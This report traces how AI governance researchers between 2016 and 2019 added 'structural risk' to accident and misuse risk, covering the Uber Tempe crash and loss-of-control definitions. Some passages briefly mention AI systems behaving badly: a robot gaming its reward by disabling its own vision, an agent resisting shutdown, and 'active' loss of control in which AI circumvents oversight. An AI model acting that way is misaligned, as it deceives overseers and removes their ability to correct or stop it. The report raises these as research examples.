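# Structural risk in early AI governance agendas, 2017–2019

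## What do accident, misuse and structural risk mean?

In the literature on artificial intelligence (AI), structural risk is the risk of harm from the way AI changes people's incentives and environment, or from the way existing incentives shape AI. Researchers at and around the University of Oxford named the idea in the late 2010s and added it to two categories their colleagues already used, accident risk and misuse risk. Accident risk is the risk of harm from an AI system that behaves in ways its makers or users did not intend. Misuse risk is the risk of harm from people who use AI unethically, most clearly with malicious intent.

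### Accidents and misuse

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from the poor design of real-world AI systems. Its running example is an imaginary office-cleaning robot. If the designer rewards the robot only for moving a box across the room, and a vase stands in the way, the robot will probably knock the vase over, because doing so doesn't reduce its reward. If the designer rewards it for an environment free of messes, it might disable its own vision so that it finds none. The designer meant no harm in either case, but the objective function, the formal score that the system learns to maximise, left out something the designer cared about.

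Amodei and colleagues traced other accidents to objectives that are impractical to check often, and to harmful behaviour during learning, as when the robot experiments with mopping strategies and puts a wet mop into an electrical outlet. These are all engineering problems, and they proposed experiments for each. At the end of the paper, they listed the deliberate abuse of machine learning and the technology's economic and social consequences as related topics.

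*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) covers the deliberate abuse of AI. It counts as malicious any practice intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. One example is spear phishing, which is fraud by a message tailored to one victim. Tailoring takes labour, so attackers have had to choose between sending a few convincing messages and sending many poor ones. An AI system that does the tailoring lets them send many convincing ones. The system works exactly as its user wishes, and the harm comes from what the user intends. "Misuse" is a somewhat broader term than malicious use. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) applies it to any unethical use of AI, with malicious motives as the clearest case, and this report uses the term in that sense from here on.

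Brundage and colleagues considered only scenarios in which someone deploys AI, or compromises an AI system, to undermine somebody else's security. They explicitly excluded mass unemployment, a "race to the bottom" on safety between competing groups, and conflicts that spiral out of control because autonomous weapons act ever faster, though they called such threats real, important and urgent. These threats don't fit easily under accidents either, since a race or a wave of unemployment can happen without a badly designed machine.

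### Harm that nobody intends

Structural risk is the risk of harm from the incentives and circumstances in which people use a technology. Such harm can occur even when the technology works properly and nobody intends harm. For example, burning fossil fuels in cars warms the climate, even though the engines work as designed and hardly any drivers want a hotter planet.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe listed climate change, segregation and war among the bad outcomes that can happen without anyone wanting them. Dafoe (2018) had called much the same idea "systemic risk" in *AI Governance*, but that phrase has since acquired other meanings, so "structural" is less likely to be misread.

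The idea draws on some basic economics. An incentive is whatever makes one choice more rewarding than another for the person choosing. A negative externality is a harm that falls on people other than those responsible for it. Dafoe described the extreme risks of advanced AI as negative externalities that would spill across borders and generations. When many people create externalities for one another, they may face a collective action problem, in which the choice that is best for each person leaves them all worse off if everyone makes it.

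An example shows how strong incentives can be. Suppose that ten towns share a valley and each can burn cheap coal. Burning coal saves a town 3 units of money a year and causes 10 units of damage, which the wind spreads evenly, 1 unit to each town. A town that burns coal therefore comes out 2 ahead whatever the other nine do, so all ten burn it. Each then saves 3 and suffers 10, a net loss of 7, when each would have lost nothing if all had abstained. A well-meaning town that gives up coal alone increases its own loss to 9 and reduces each neighbour's loss only from 7 to 6.

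A rule that binds all ten towns would solve the problem, and within a country, legislatures, regulators and courts can impose one. This is harder between countries because, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe pointed out, states have no legitimate authority above them, so they must agree on limits, find technical means to monitor compliance, and muster the political will to punish violators.

### What it means for a system to obey

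We need a standard of good behaviour to ask whether well-behaved AI can cause harm. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, gave a widely read one in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018). He called an AI system aligned with an operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. He later used the more exact name "intent alignment", for example in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP.

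The definition concerns only motives, not competence. If an assistant buys apples because it believes its employer likes them, but the employer prefers oranges, Christiano would still call the assistant aligned. An aligned AI may also misread an instruction, overlook a side effect, or even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. Christiano conceded that the definition was very imprecise, partly because nobody knows quite how words such as "motive" apply to a machine.

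A controllable system meets a stricter test than an aligned one. An aligned system need only try to do what its operator intends, while a controllable system does it and can be corrected or switched off by the operator. Amodei and colleagues treated the off switch as an interesting problem in its own right, since an agent pursuing a goal might block a human who wants to shut it down. Supposing that every AI system is controllable is therefore a strong assumption, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of the evidence on AI risks, still describes alignment as an open scientific problem. The assumption is useful because it isolates the harm that would remain even if engineers made every system controllable.

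Alignment and controllability are relations between a system and its operator. They don't cover relations between operators, so two rival armies could each own a perfectly obedient system and give orders that, combined, ruin them both.

### Two senses of losing control

People speak of "losing control" of AI in at least two senses, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

In an operational loss of control, events move too fast or too unpredictably for the people in charge to manage. Financial markets had one in the "flash crash" of 2010. By Dafoe's account, automated trading programs produced 20,000 erroneous trades and a sudden trillion-dollar fall in the value of US markets, and automated safety mechanisms stopped the crash before any human could intervene. Regulators have installed circuit breakers, which halt trading in a stock when its price moves too quickly. An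 article in Foreign Policy (2018) warned that battlefields have no such device, and that a "flash war" would be far worse than a crash.

Richard Danzig's *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that complex, opaque and interacting technologies will produce accidents, emergent effects and sabotage. Danzig expects the American national security establishment to lose control of its creations a number of times as a result. He thinks keeping "humans in the loop" helps little, and will help less over time. He draws on experience with nuclear weapons, aviation and digital systems, but admits that nobody can reliably estimate the risks. The loss of control he describes happens in episodes, and he urges the US military to plan for coping and recovery.

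A lasting loss of human control is a state in which humans together can no longer steer their future or recover the ability to do so. Extinction is the extreme case. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes a slower one, in which AI replaces human work and thought in one domain after another until people have little influence over the systems that govern their lives. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticises that scenario, summarises it as an effectively irreversible drift in which institutions stop serving human interests. An operational loss can become a lasting one, for instance if a war that no one managed to stop killed everybody. The flash crash did not lead to a lasting loss. A lasting loss might also happen without any single day on which events got out of control.

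Present-day definitions of loss of control differ on whether the loss is permanent. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compared definitions across the field and found that some imply there is no clear path to regaining control, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily imply that the loss is irreversible. The playbook proposes a scale with three levels. "Deviation" causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, but people can still contain it, perhaps with great difficulty. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, with human extinction as the example. Bounded loss corresponds roughly to a grave operational loss, and strict loss to the lasting kind. The match is imperfect because the playbook leaves out human disempowerment as too uncertain, so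 its scale has no clear place for an outcome in which humanity survives but is disempowered.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) repeats a distinction from the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* between "active" and "passive" loss of control. In active loss of control, AI systems circumvent or oppose human oversight. Passive loss of control can happen even when the systems obey, because people hand important decisions to them under competitive pressure or out of trust in their judgement.

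Official categories tend to hide that possibility. The 2026 edition of the report lists loss of control under malfunctions, and ASIS International, an association of security professionals, summarised it as at least one AI system operating beyond anyone's control. The report covers effects on jobs and personal autonomy in a different chapter, under "systemic risks". The European code, however, classes loss of control itself as a systemic risk. In recent documents, the phrase may not have the meaning Dafoe gave it in 2018.

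### AI governance as a field, 2017–2019

The people who developed the structural category worked in a new and very small field. Dafoe defined AI governance as the study of how humanity can best navigate the transition to advanced AI systems. He directed the Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI), part of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. In its annual report, GovAI (2018) described the field as in its infancy and said it had a core team of five full-time researchers and a network of affiliates at places such as Yale and ETH Zurich. Funding was beginning to arrive. The Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, had recently awarded £13.3 million to the institute as a whole, and the Future of Life Institute, a charity, had given GovAI $276,000.

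The figure of five covers the staff of one centre, not the whole field. Interest in AI policy in general was much greater. Zwetsloot and Dafoe counted dozens of government hearings and nearly 20 national AI plans by early 2019. But the group concerned with extreme risks remained tiny. Dafoe wrote his agenda for scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who prioritise extreme stakes, many of them in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources.

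The author list of *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* gives a fair picture of that circle. Seven of its 26 authors, including Dafoe, listed the Future of Humanity Institute as an affiliation, four came from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, and three came from the company OpenAI. Two of the 26, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, had also co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The structural category therefore came from colleagues of the people working on accident and misuse risk, and partly from those same people, rather than from outside critics.

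Dafoe distinguished AI safety, which deals with how people build AI, from his own field, AI governance, which deals with the institutions and contexts in which they build and use it. He thought the two labels could together cover all the work needed for beneficial AI. Suppose AI safety succeeds completely, so that every system obeys its operator, who can switch it off, and suppose no operator is malicious. Could serious harm still follow, even a lasting loss of human control?

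## How did a third kind of risk enter the agendas between 2017 and 2019?

Between 2016 and 2019, researchers called the third category of risk "other", "strategic", "emergent", "system-level" and "systemic" before settling on "structural". These labels covered overlapping but slightly different sets of harms.

### "Other" and "strategic" risks

The Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker that also funded the Future of Humanity Institute, made an early attempt to describe a third kind of risk. In the 2016 essay *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky explained why the organisation was making AI a major priority. Besides misuse risks and accident risks, he described a leftover category of "other risks", which come from the widespread use of AI rather than from a particular accident or misuse. His main example was that automating driving and much of manufacturing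 could increase inequality and worsen many people's job prospects.

Karnofsky expected to spend less effort on this class of risk. He thought such harms would probably develop gradually, giving society chances to respond, and were less likely than misuse or accidents to amount to a global catastrophe. He also thought people neglected them somewhat less. He called the ranking tentative and said it could easily change.

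Karnofsky also discussed competition in the essay, but under accidents rather than as a separate type of risk. He wrote that institutions racing to deploy powerful AI systems might take too few precautions, which would make accidents more likely.

A year later, his colleague Daniel Dewey gave competition more prominence. In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, a talk to effective altruists, Dewey (2017) divided the risks into "misalignment risks", where AI systems don't reliably do what their operators want, and "strategic risks", which come from how governments, companies and other powerful actors respond to the prospect of AI. His examples of strategic risks were pre-emptive conflict and arms races. He discussed strategic risks first because he thought effective altruists had historically emphasized them less.

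Dewey's strategic risks differed from the later category of structural risk. He still assigned some of the harms to the two older categories, misuse and accidents: a government that used a lead in AI for its own narrow benefit would be misusing it, and a race would increase the risk of accidents. He did not list unemployment. He also admitted that Open Philanthropy didn't really know how to build a field around strategic risks, because no existing academic discipline contained the people it needed, whereas for misalignment it could simply fund professors and students of machine learning.

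Dafoe gave a similar explanation for the late start. In an interview published in 2018, he said that interest in AI strategy, as the political side of the subject was then called, had lagged about two years behind interest in AI safety. AI researchers were the first to see a safety problem, and they could start work on it themselves. Social scientists and policymakers were further from the technology.

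### From near-term challenges to "systemic risks"

Dafoe wrote the first draft of his research agenda in July 2017 and released version 1.0 on 27 August 2018. In talks from the period, he discussed some of the ideas before they had a common name.

In *Governing the AI Revolution*, a set of slides for machine-learning researchers, Dafoe listed "some extreme challenges from near-term AI". The slides are undated but cite work from 2017. The list starts with mass labour displacement and inequality, continues with AI oligopolies, surveillance and control, nuclear stability, and military advantage, and ends with a single item for "Accident/Emergent/Other Risks". This roughly reverses the order used by Karnofsky, who had put accidents and misuse first and everything else last.

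Dafoe had no collective term for the items above that line. The word "systemic" occurs on only one slide, about the cost of making AI safe, where he contrasted local risks with "systemic/global/catastrophic" ones. There it describes how far a harm spreads rather than how it arises.

By the following spring "systemic" had become his name for nearly the whole list. Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, published an interview with him on 18 May for 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on using their careers to do good. Robert Wiblin asked what he would say to sceptics who think superintelligence is far off or not very dangerous. Dafoe answered with a thought experiment. Suppose that scientific progress in AI algorithms stopped, and that Moore's Law, the long trend towards more powerful computer chips, stopped too. People would only collect more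 data, build more sensors and add more computers. Even then, he said, he could see "some extreme systemic risks", and he named four:

- mass unemployment and inequality;
- a world market in which a few AI companies dominate and countries return to economic nationalism;
- surveillance of whole populations, with robots to repress them;
- the exposure of the submarines and mobile missiles on which nuclear retaliation depends.

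This thought experiment differs from the one that ended the previous section, because Dafoe assumed no further progress in AI but did not rule out malice. The list included a dictator who orders autonomous weapons to fire on a crowd because human soldiers might refuse. This is clearly misuse, since the dictator intends the harm and the weapons work as he wishes. So "systemic" in the interview seems to mean roughly what it had meant on the slide, harm on the scale of a whole society. Dafoe's point was that such harm could come soon and from modest technology.

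In February 2018, Brundage, Dafoe and colleagues excluded several threats from their report. They called unemployment an "indirect" threat, but they called races and runaway conflicts "system-level" because these come from "the dynamic interaction between non-malicious actors".

The August agenda has a definition much closer to this one. In section 3.2, Dafoe described "AI accident risks" as the risks of undesired outcomes from a particular, intentionally designed AI system. He distinguished these from "AI systemic risks", the risks of undesired outcomes that can emerge from a system of competing and cooperating agents and that new forms of AI can amplify. Some of these outcomes, he wrote, may be very traditional, such as an inadvertent nuclear war. He said explicitly that such a war need not result from an accident or misuse. AI might instead change the strategic situation faster than states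 could build the understandings, norms and institutions to cope. "Systemic" now described where a harm comes from. Dafoe may have shortened the term from February's "system-level threats", though he didn't say so.

Dafoe called this view of AI risk "relatively neglected", which seems to conflict with Karnofsky's view that "other risks" were less neglected than accidents and misuse. The two men probably had different harms in mind. Karnofsky was thinking of jobs and inequality, which economists already studied. Dafoe was thinking of war, and was writing in a chapter on AI safety, a field that had developed around the behaviour of individual machines. Karnofsky also gave these harms a low priority partly because he expected them to arrive slowly, whereas in Dafoe's example the danger comes from how quickly AI changes the situation. If Karnofsky was right about the pace, ordinary politics would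 have time to deal with many of these harms, but neither man offered much evidence about how fast they were likely to arrive.

The third kind of risk still had no settled name in August 2018. In the next paragraph, Dafoe wrote of "accident, misuse, and emergent risks", returning to the word "emergent" from his slides.

### How Dafoe arranged the 2018 agenda

The agenda is 53 pages long and consists largely of questions, which Dafoe grouped into three clusters. He explained the grouping by comparing AI governance to building a new city. The "technical landscape" covers what AI can do, how fast it is improving and how hard it is to make safe, and corresponds to the price and strength of steel. "AI politics" corresponds to the quarrels among developers, residents and businesses and the ways they might cooperate. "AI ideal governance" covers what people would build if they could cooperate well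 enough, and corresponds to the master plan.

Dafoe had called that last cluster "AI governance" on the slides and in the interview, but by August he was using the term for the field as a whole. He described ideal governance as the least developed part of both the document and the field.

Before he reached the clusters, he named four sources of catastrophic risk:

- **Robust totalitarianism.** Lie detection, social manipulation, autonomous weapons and ubiquitous sensors could shift power from the public to elites and leaders.
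- **Great-power war**, possibly nuclear. One state might attack to prevent a rival from gaining an advantage, or a crisis might escalate faster than humans could manage.
- **Superhuman AI that is not fully aligned with human values.** Dafoe thought this risk was probably much greater if laboratories and countries were racing.
- **"Systematic value erosion from competition"**, which could occur even if humanity escaped the other three.

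In a footnote at the end of the list, he thanked Daniel Dewey for suggesting "this clear statement of the risks".

These four risks don't fit neatly into the accident, misuse and systemic categories, and Dafoe did not sort them that way. Misaligned AI is an accident risk, but a race makes it worse. Totalitarianism looks mostly like misuse, though cheap surveillance could shift power towards governments before any leader planned to exploit it. Inadvertent war and value erosion fit the systemic definition best, since both arise from how several actors respond to one another.

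Jobs, power and war take up much of the fourteen-page AI politics cluster, which Dafoe arranged by arena. A chapter on domestic politics covers forms of government, inequality, job displacement and public opinion. A chapter on the international economy covers oligopoly and national champions, and one on international security covers autonomous weapons, state control of research, and races. None of the headings contains the word "systemic". Dafoe defines the term in the chapter on AI safety, in the technical cluster, and his only example is nuclear war.

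He also set priorities by arena. He thought domestic questions would generally matter less if artificial general intelligence (AI that can reason across many domains) arrived within ten years. He thought economic questions would matter most until AI brought a strategic military benefit, after which security considerations would probably dominate.

That arrangement suits an agenda meant to recruit specialists, because a labour economist and a nuclear strategist can each find a chapter to work on. It is less helpful to a reader who wants to know what could still go wrong if every machine worked and nobody meant harm, because the answer is scattered over several chapters and mixed with cases of deliberate repression. In 2018 the structural idea was more a programme of research than a type of risk, and the nearest thing to a common thread was Dafoe's description of the whole politics cluster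 as being about actors with contending motives and the "mutually harmful dynamics" that could arise between them.

### "Structural" replaces "systemic"

Remco Zwetsloot, a doctoral student in political science at Yale, was among those Dafoe had especially thanked in the agenda for their help. On 11 February 2019 Zwetsloot and Dafoe published their article on Lawfare, a website about law and national security. They wrote that dividing AI risks into misuse and accidents had become "a prevailing approach in the field", found in introductory discussions of AI and in the comments of scholars and journalists. They proposed adding a structural perspective. They took the word "structural" from social scientists, who contrast "structure", the circumstances in which people act, with "agency", what individuals choose to do. They dropped the older word, "systemic", without mentioning it.

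The article grouped under one heading most of what Dafoe had spread across his politics chapters. Zwetsloot and Dafoe discussed nuclear deterrence and cyber conflict, then added monopolistic markets, labour displacement and the erosion of privacy. They said that none of these harms needed an accident or obvious misuse. That condition removed the ambiguity of the 2018 interview. Their examples did not include robots that fire on crowds, which Dafoe had called a systemic risk nine months earlier.

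Zwetsloot and Dafoe also left out value erosion. The gravest outcome in their article is nuclear war, and they did not discuss whether humanity might permanently lose control of its future. This may be because they were writing about government policy initiatives for readers who worked on security and law, whereas Dafoe had written the agenda for people who gave priority to extreme risks. The best-known statement of structural risk therefore omits the most extreme possibility on Dafoe's own list.

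In July 2019, three researchers at OpenAI, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, broadened the term "structural risks" in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They credited the term to Zwetsloot and Dafoe but used it for the broader impact of AI on society and its institutions. They counted only technical accidents as accidents and only the direct misapplication of a system as misuse. Structural risks were those that didn't quite fit either category, including joblessness, military conflict and threats to political and social institutions. This category is close to Karnofsky's "other risks" of 2016, but it also includes war.

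Askell and colleagues also treated structural risk as something a company's product might introduce and the company should therefore assess before release. Their paper was mainly about competition between companies, which they saw as a reason developers might neglect all three kinds of risk.

| Document | Date | Term used | Harms covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | 2016 | "Other risks" | Job losses and inequality |
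| Dewey | 2017 | "Strategic risks" | Pre-emptive conflict, arms races, one actor's misuse of a lead in AI |
| Dafoe, slides | Undated, about 2017 | "Extreme challenges"; "emergent" risks in the last item | Job losses, oligopoly, surveillance, nuclear instability, military advantage |
| Brundage and colleagues | February 2018 | "Indirect" and "system-level" threats | Mass unemployment; safety races and runaway conflicts |
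| Wiblin and Harris, interview with Dafoe | May 2018 | "Extreme systemic risks" | Job losses, oligopoly, surveillance and repression, nuclear instability |
| Dafoe, agenda | August 2018 | "AI systemic risks"; also "emergent risks" | Inadvertent nuclear war, as the one example |
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | February 2019 | "Structural" perspective and risks | Nuclear and cyber escalation, monopoly, job losses, loss of privacy |
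| Askell and colleagues | July 2019 | "Structural risks" | Joblessness, military conflict, threats to institutions |

Most of the writers in the table were in close touch, so it is not good evidence that several groups reached the same idea independently. Miles Brundage commented on Dafoe's agenda, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe thanked Brundage and Amanda Askell for help with the Lawfare article. Five months later, Askell and Brundage adopted a colleague's term for an idea they had already discussed with him.

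A wider group of researchers had studied the harms themselves. On the danger of nuclear war, Dafoe cited a 2017 working paper by Michael Horowitz, Paul Scharre and Alex Velez-Green and a 2018 paper from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. On automation and inequality, he cited the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledged that other researchers had already described what they themselves "would identify as structural mechanisms" behind monopoly, job losses and the erosion of privacy. They added the claim that these harms and the danger of nuclear escalation belong in the same category.

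## What makes a risk structural, and is it a separate category?

Zwetsloot and Dafoe made a claim about causes when they put nuclear escalation, monopoly and lost jobs under one heading. That claim is worth checking against particular cases.

### The last link in the chain

Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that the two older categories, misuse and accidents, lead analysts to look at the last link in a chain of causes, either the person who misused the technology or the system that behaved in an unintended way. These analysts tend to favour remedies that act on that link, such as ethical guidelines for engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology, and punishment for offenders. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought the chain was often much longer and offered many more places to intervene.

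They then compared the counterfactuals behind each view, or the changes that would have prevented the harm. For misuse, the change is usually that a malicious individual had different motives or no access to the technology. For accidents, it is that an engineer was more patient, competent or cautious. In both cases, changing one agent makes harm much less likely. The structural perspective starts from the assumption that in many situations such a change would leave the level of risk basically the same.

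They compared the situation to an avalanche. If snow lies on a steep enough slope, almost anything might set it off, so keeping one skier away achieves little. It may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that AI and the structure around it influence each other. AI can push even capable, well-meaning decision-makers into expensive or dangerous choices. They suggested asking whether a technology makes defence harder to tell apart from attack, whether it creates new trade-offs between private gain and public harm, and whether it makes a competition look winner-take-all. For instance, if AI made a state fear for its nuclear forces, the state might escalate early in a crisis. Even if no AI were used in the fighting, AI would have made the war more likely.

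Structure can also shape AI. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, understood that autonomous weapons carried a serious risk of accidents. He still expected the United States to adopt them if its adversaries did and gained an advantage by operating at machine speed. If such a weapon then killed the wrong people, it would look like an ordinary accident, but military rivalry would be part of the cause.

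This second direction of influence makes it hard to treat structural risk as a third category beside accidents and misuse, because an accident with a structural cause would belong to two categories. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mostly avoided the problem by writing about a structural "perspective" that should complement the other two. But near the end of the article they also wrote of "structural risks", as if these were a kind of risk. Later writers have followed both usages.

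### Railways and the First World War

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example is the outbreak of war in 1914. According to one prominent interpretation, Europe's railways helped cause the war. Armies mobilised by train on interlocking schedules, so governments had to decide quickly and could not easily mobilise only part of their forces. A country that waited risked facing an enemy already in position. Fear of attack could therefore lead to a general war even though the railways worked as intended and nobody misused them.

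The British historian A. J. P. Taylor made the best-known case for this view in *War by Timetable* (1969). A famous exchange on 1 August 1914 seems to support it. Kaiser Wilhelm II wanted to send the German army only against Russia, but his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, told him that nobody could improvise such a change to the plan.

Other historians doubt that timetables mattered so much. In *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (1990), Marc Trachtenberg argued that political leaders understood what mobilisation would lead to and did not simply lose control of events. Fritz Fischer and his followers put much more of the responsibility on German leaders' aims. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledged in a sentence that historians and political scientists still debate the importance of the railways, but said the example illustrated their broader point.

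The railway example illustrates how a technology could do harm while working as intended, but it is weaker evidence that this has happened. If Fischer is right, a few men in Berlin could have prevented the war by choosing differently, and their motives explain more about the war than the railways do.

### Structure in international relations theory

Zwetsloot and Dafoe did not name a theorist as the source of their contrast between structure and agency. But both were political scientists, and the classic structural theorist in the study of international relations is Kenneth Waltz. In *Man, the State, and War* (1959), Waltz sorted the proposed causes of war into three groups: human nature, the internal character of particular states, and the international system, in which no authority above states can stop them from fighting.

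Waltz developed the last kind of explanation in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He argued that states without a common government must look after their own security, which pushes both democracies and dictatorships to arm and balance against powerful rivals. Replacing a leader therefore changes less than people expect, because the successor faces the same rivals. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's counterfactual test uses much the same reasoning.

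Zwetsloot and Dafoe use "structure" much more loosely than Waltz did. For Waltz, the structure of international politics was mainly the absence of a world government and the distribution of power among states. He regarded nuclear weapons as something states possess rather than as part of the structure. Zwetsloot and Dafoe count almost any set of incentives as structure, including an engineer's worries about his career. This lets them apply the idea to companies and technologies, but it also makes it harder to find a situation without structure.

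The avalanche comparison has a related weakness. Skiers don't make the slope, but AI companies make up much of the structure they act within, since the pressure on each company consists largely of what the others are doing. A large enough company might change that structure for everyone by behaving differently.

### The Uber crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe used the crash to show how structure shapes AI. By their account, commentators first blamed the car's "incredibly brittle" vision system, but later investigations showed that the car had detected Herzberg early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned that brake off because they feared that an overly sensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors,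 and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, adopted its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), nine months after the Lawfare article. The report's findings support only part of this account.

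The car's perception had failed, as the early commentators supposed. Its sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a vehicle again, and later a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it could not predict her path. Uber had also not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The software registered an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact.

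The NTSB also found that two separate emergency brakes were involved:

- **Volvo's brake.** The car was a Volvo with factory-fitted automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber told investigators that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might misread each other's signals. They also said that the car's brake module had no way to decide which system's commands should take priority.
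- **Uber's brake.** Uber's own software could brake too, but in an emergency it held back for one second, while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. After that it braked hard only if doing so would avoid the collision entirely. Uber said it had added the delay because it was worried about false alarms, which could cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres.

By the time Uber's software recognised the danger, Uber's brake could not have prevented the crash within its design limits, but Volvo's might have. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk across the road. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, in Britain, replicated the crash on a closed course with a dummy and found that the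 standard car either missed the dummy or slowed down a great deal. So Zwetsloot and Dafoe were probably right that Volvo's disabled brake could have saved Herzberg's life.

The evidence about Uber's motives is weaker than the technical evidence that it had disabled the Volvo brake. The NTSB gave technical reasons for both braking decisions. Employees, however, told Business Insider that Uber had turned off emergency braking partly to impress Dara Khosrowshahi, the chief executive, on a ride planned for about April. In a longer investigation, Business Insider described engineers who made "dangerous trade-offs with safety" because managers had told them to create a smooth ride. The two explanations are compatible, because braking for imaginary obstacles makes a car harder to test and also makes the ride unpleasant.

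The NTSB, however, determined that the probable cause was the car's human operator, who failed to watch the road because she was distracted by a television show streaming on her phone. It estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to act. It also faulted Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators, and failing to guard against automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that rarely fails. It traced all three failings to Uber's inadequate safety culture. Lesser factors were Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgement, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

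Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, used almost the same image as Zwetsloot and Dafoe. He called the collision "the last link of a long chain" of an organisation's actions and decisions, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car Crash Death* (2019). But most of the links his agency identified were inside one company rather than in competition between companies.

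### Applying the test to the crash

Taken literally, the claim that the risk would have stayed much the same if one agent had behaved differently is false for the Uber collision. An attentive operator would probably have avoided the collision or made it less severe. Uber could also have prevented it by leaving Volvo's automatic braking on, or perhaps by keeping a second operator in the car, as it had until about five months earlier.

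But the test gives a different result if we replace the operator and leave her circumstances alone. Another person would also have sat alone at night, watching a system that rarely needed help. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. That person might not have watched television, but they might well have been looking away too. The NTSB cited consistent research findings that humans are very bad at monitoring automation.

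The same question arises for the company. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two operators in each car and moved its radars to a different frequency so that Volvo's automatic braking could stay active. It also phased out the one-second delay. Uber was still trying to catch up with Waymo and General Motors, so competition evidently didn't prevent a company in this market from being more careful. However, the fatal crash had changed Uber's incentives, because Arizona had suspended its tests and federal investigators were examining its decisions. We therefore can't tell from comparing Uber before and after the crash how much of the change came from better management and how much from new pressure to manage well.

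Regulation was also part of the structure. When Uber began testing in Arizona, the state's only requirement for the driving system was that someone inside or outside the vehicle could direct its movement if necessary. At the federal level, developers could choose whether to submit safety assessments. The NTSB recommended that the federal government make those assessments mandatory and that Arizona require an application before testing. These requirements would also apply to Uber's competitors.

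### A category or a perspective?

Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, used the Uber crash as an example of an AI risk with a structural cause. They wrongly wrote that a passenger had died. They said the crash could also be described as an accident, because the engineers had shown some incompetence, and they saw no contradiction between the two descriptions. They treated structure primarily as a perspective that one can take on any risk.

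They concluded that if every risk can have structural causes, it makes no sense to ask what proportion of the existential risk from AI, the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster, is structural. In their view, analysts should instead ask how important structural causes are for a particular risk, or how far a change in incentives would reduce it compared with other measures.

A hypothetical example shows why it is misleading to divide a risk into accident and structural shares. Suppose a company's hurried release of a new system carries a 10 per cent chance of disaster. Better engineering alone would cut the chance to 2 per cent, a reduction of 8 percentage points. An agreement among competitors to slow down would, on its own, cut it to 3 per cent, a reduction of 7 points. If we called these reductions the accident share and the structural share, they would add up to 15 points of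 a 10-point risk. Someone choosing between the two measures needs to know how much each would reduce the risk, and the figures do show that.

Clarke and Whittlestone still thought it useful to distinguish two groups of risks, which match Zwetsloot and Dafoe's two directions of influence. The first group contains AI risks with structural causes, such as the crash. The second contains "non-AI" risks partly caused by AI, such as a nuclear war that becomes more likely because AI makes submarines easier to find. Both groups overlap with the older categories of accidents and misuse. A few cases are neither accidents nor misuse, such as scenarios in which competent, well-meaning people gradually hand control to AI systems to stay competitive. In a footnote, Clarke and Whittlestone accepted that someone could define structural risks as those in which structural causes are especially important, but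 warned that this category would have vague boundaries.

In a later reply to a comment on the post, its author was more doubtful about the whole scheme. The author wrote that things go wrong through malice, incompetence or incentives, and often through a complicated mixture of all three. One could sort risks by which "mostly" caused them, but it was unclear what "mostly" meant.

### Responsibility for negligence

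The dispute over categories is partly about blame. Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, argued that both words give a false picture of how AI might cause a catastrophe. "Misuse" suggests a villain who wants to destroy the world, which almost nobody does. "Accident" suggests that nobody could have foreseen the outcome, which excuses researchers and companies who should have known better. Krueger expected something in between, because he thought most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves.

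He therefore thought that the large majority of existential risk from AI was structural, "like climate change". He then recommended Clarke and Whittlestone's post as a primer, although they had said that such proportions make no sense. His claim is easier to defend if it means that bad incentives contribute heavily to most of the risk, but that would not imply that accidents contribute little.

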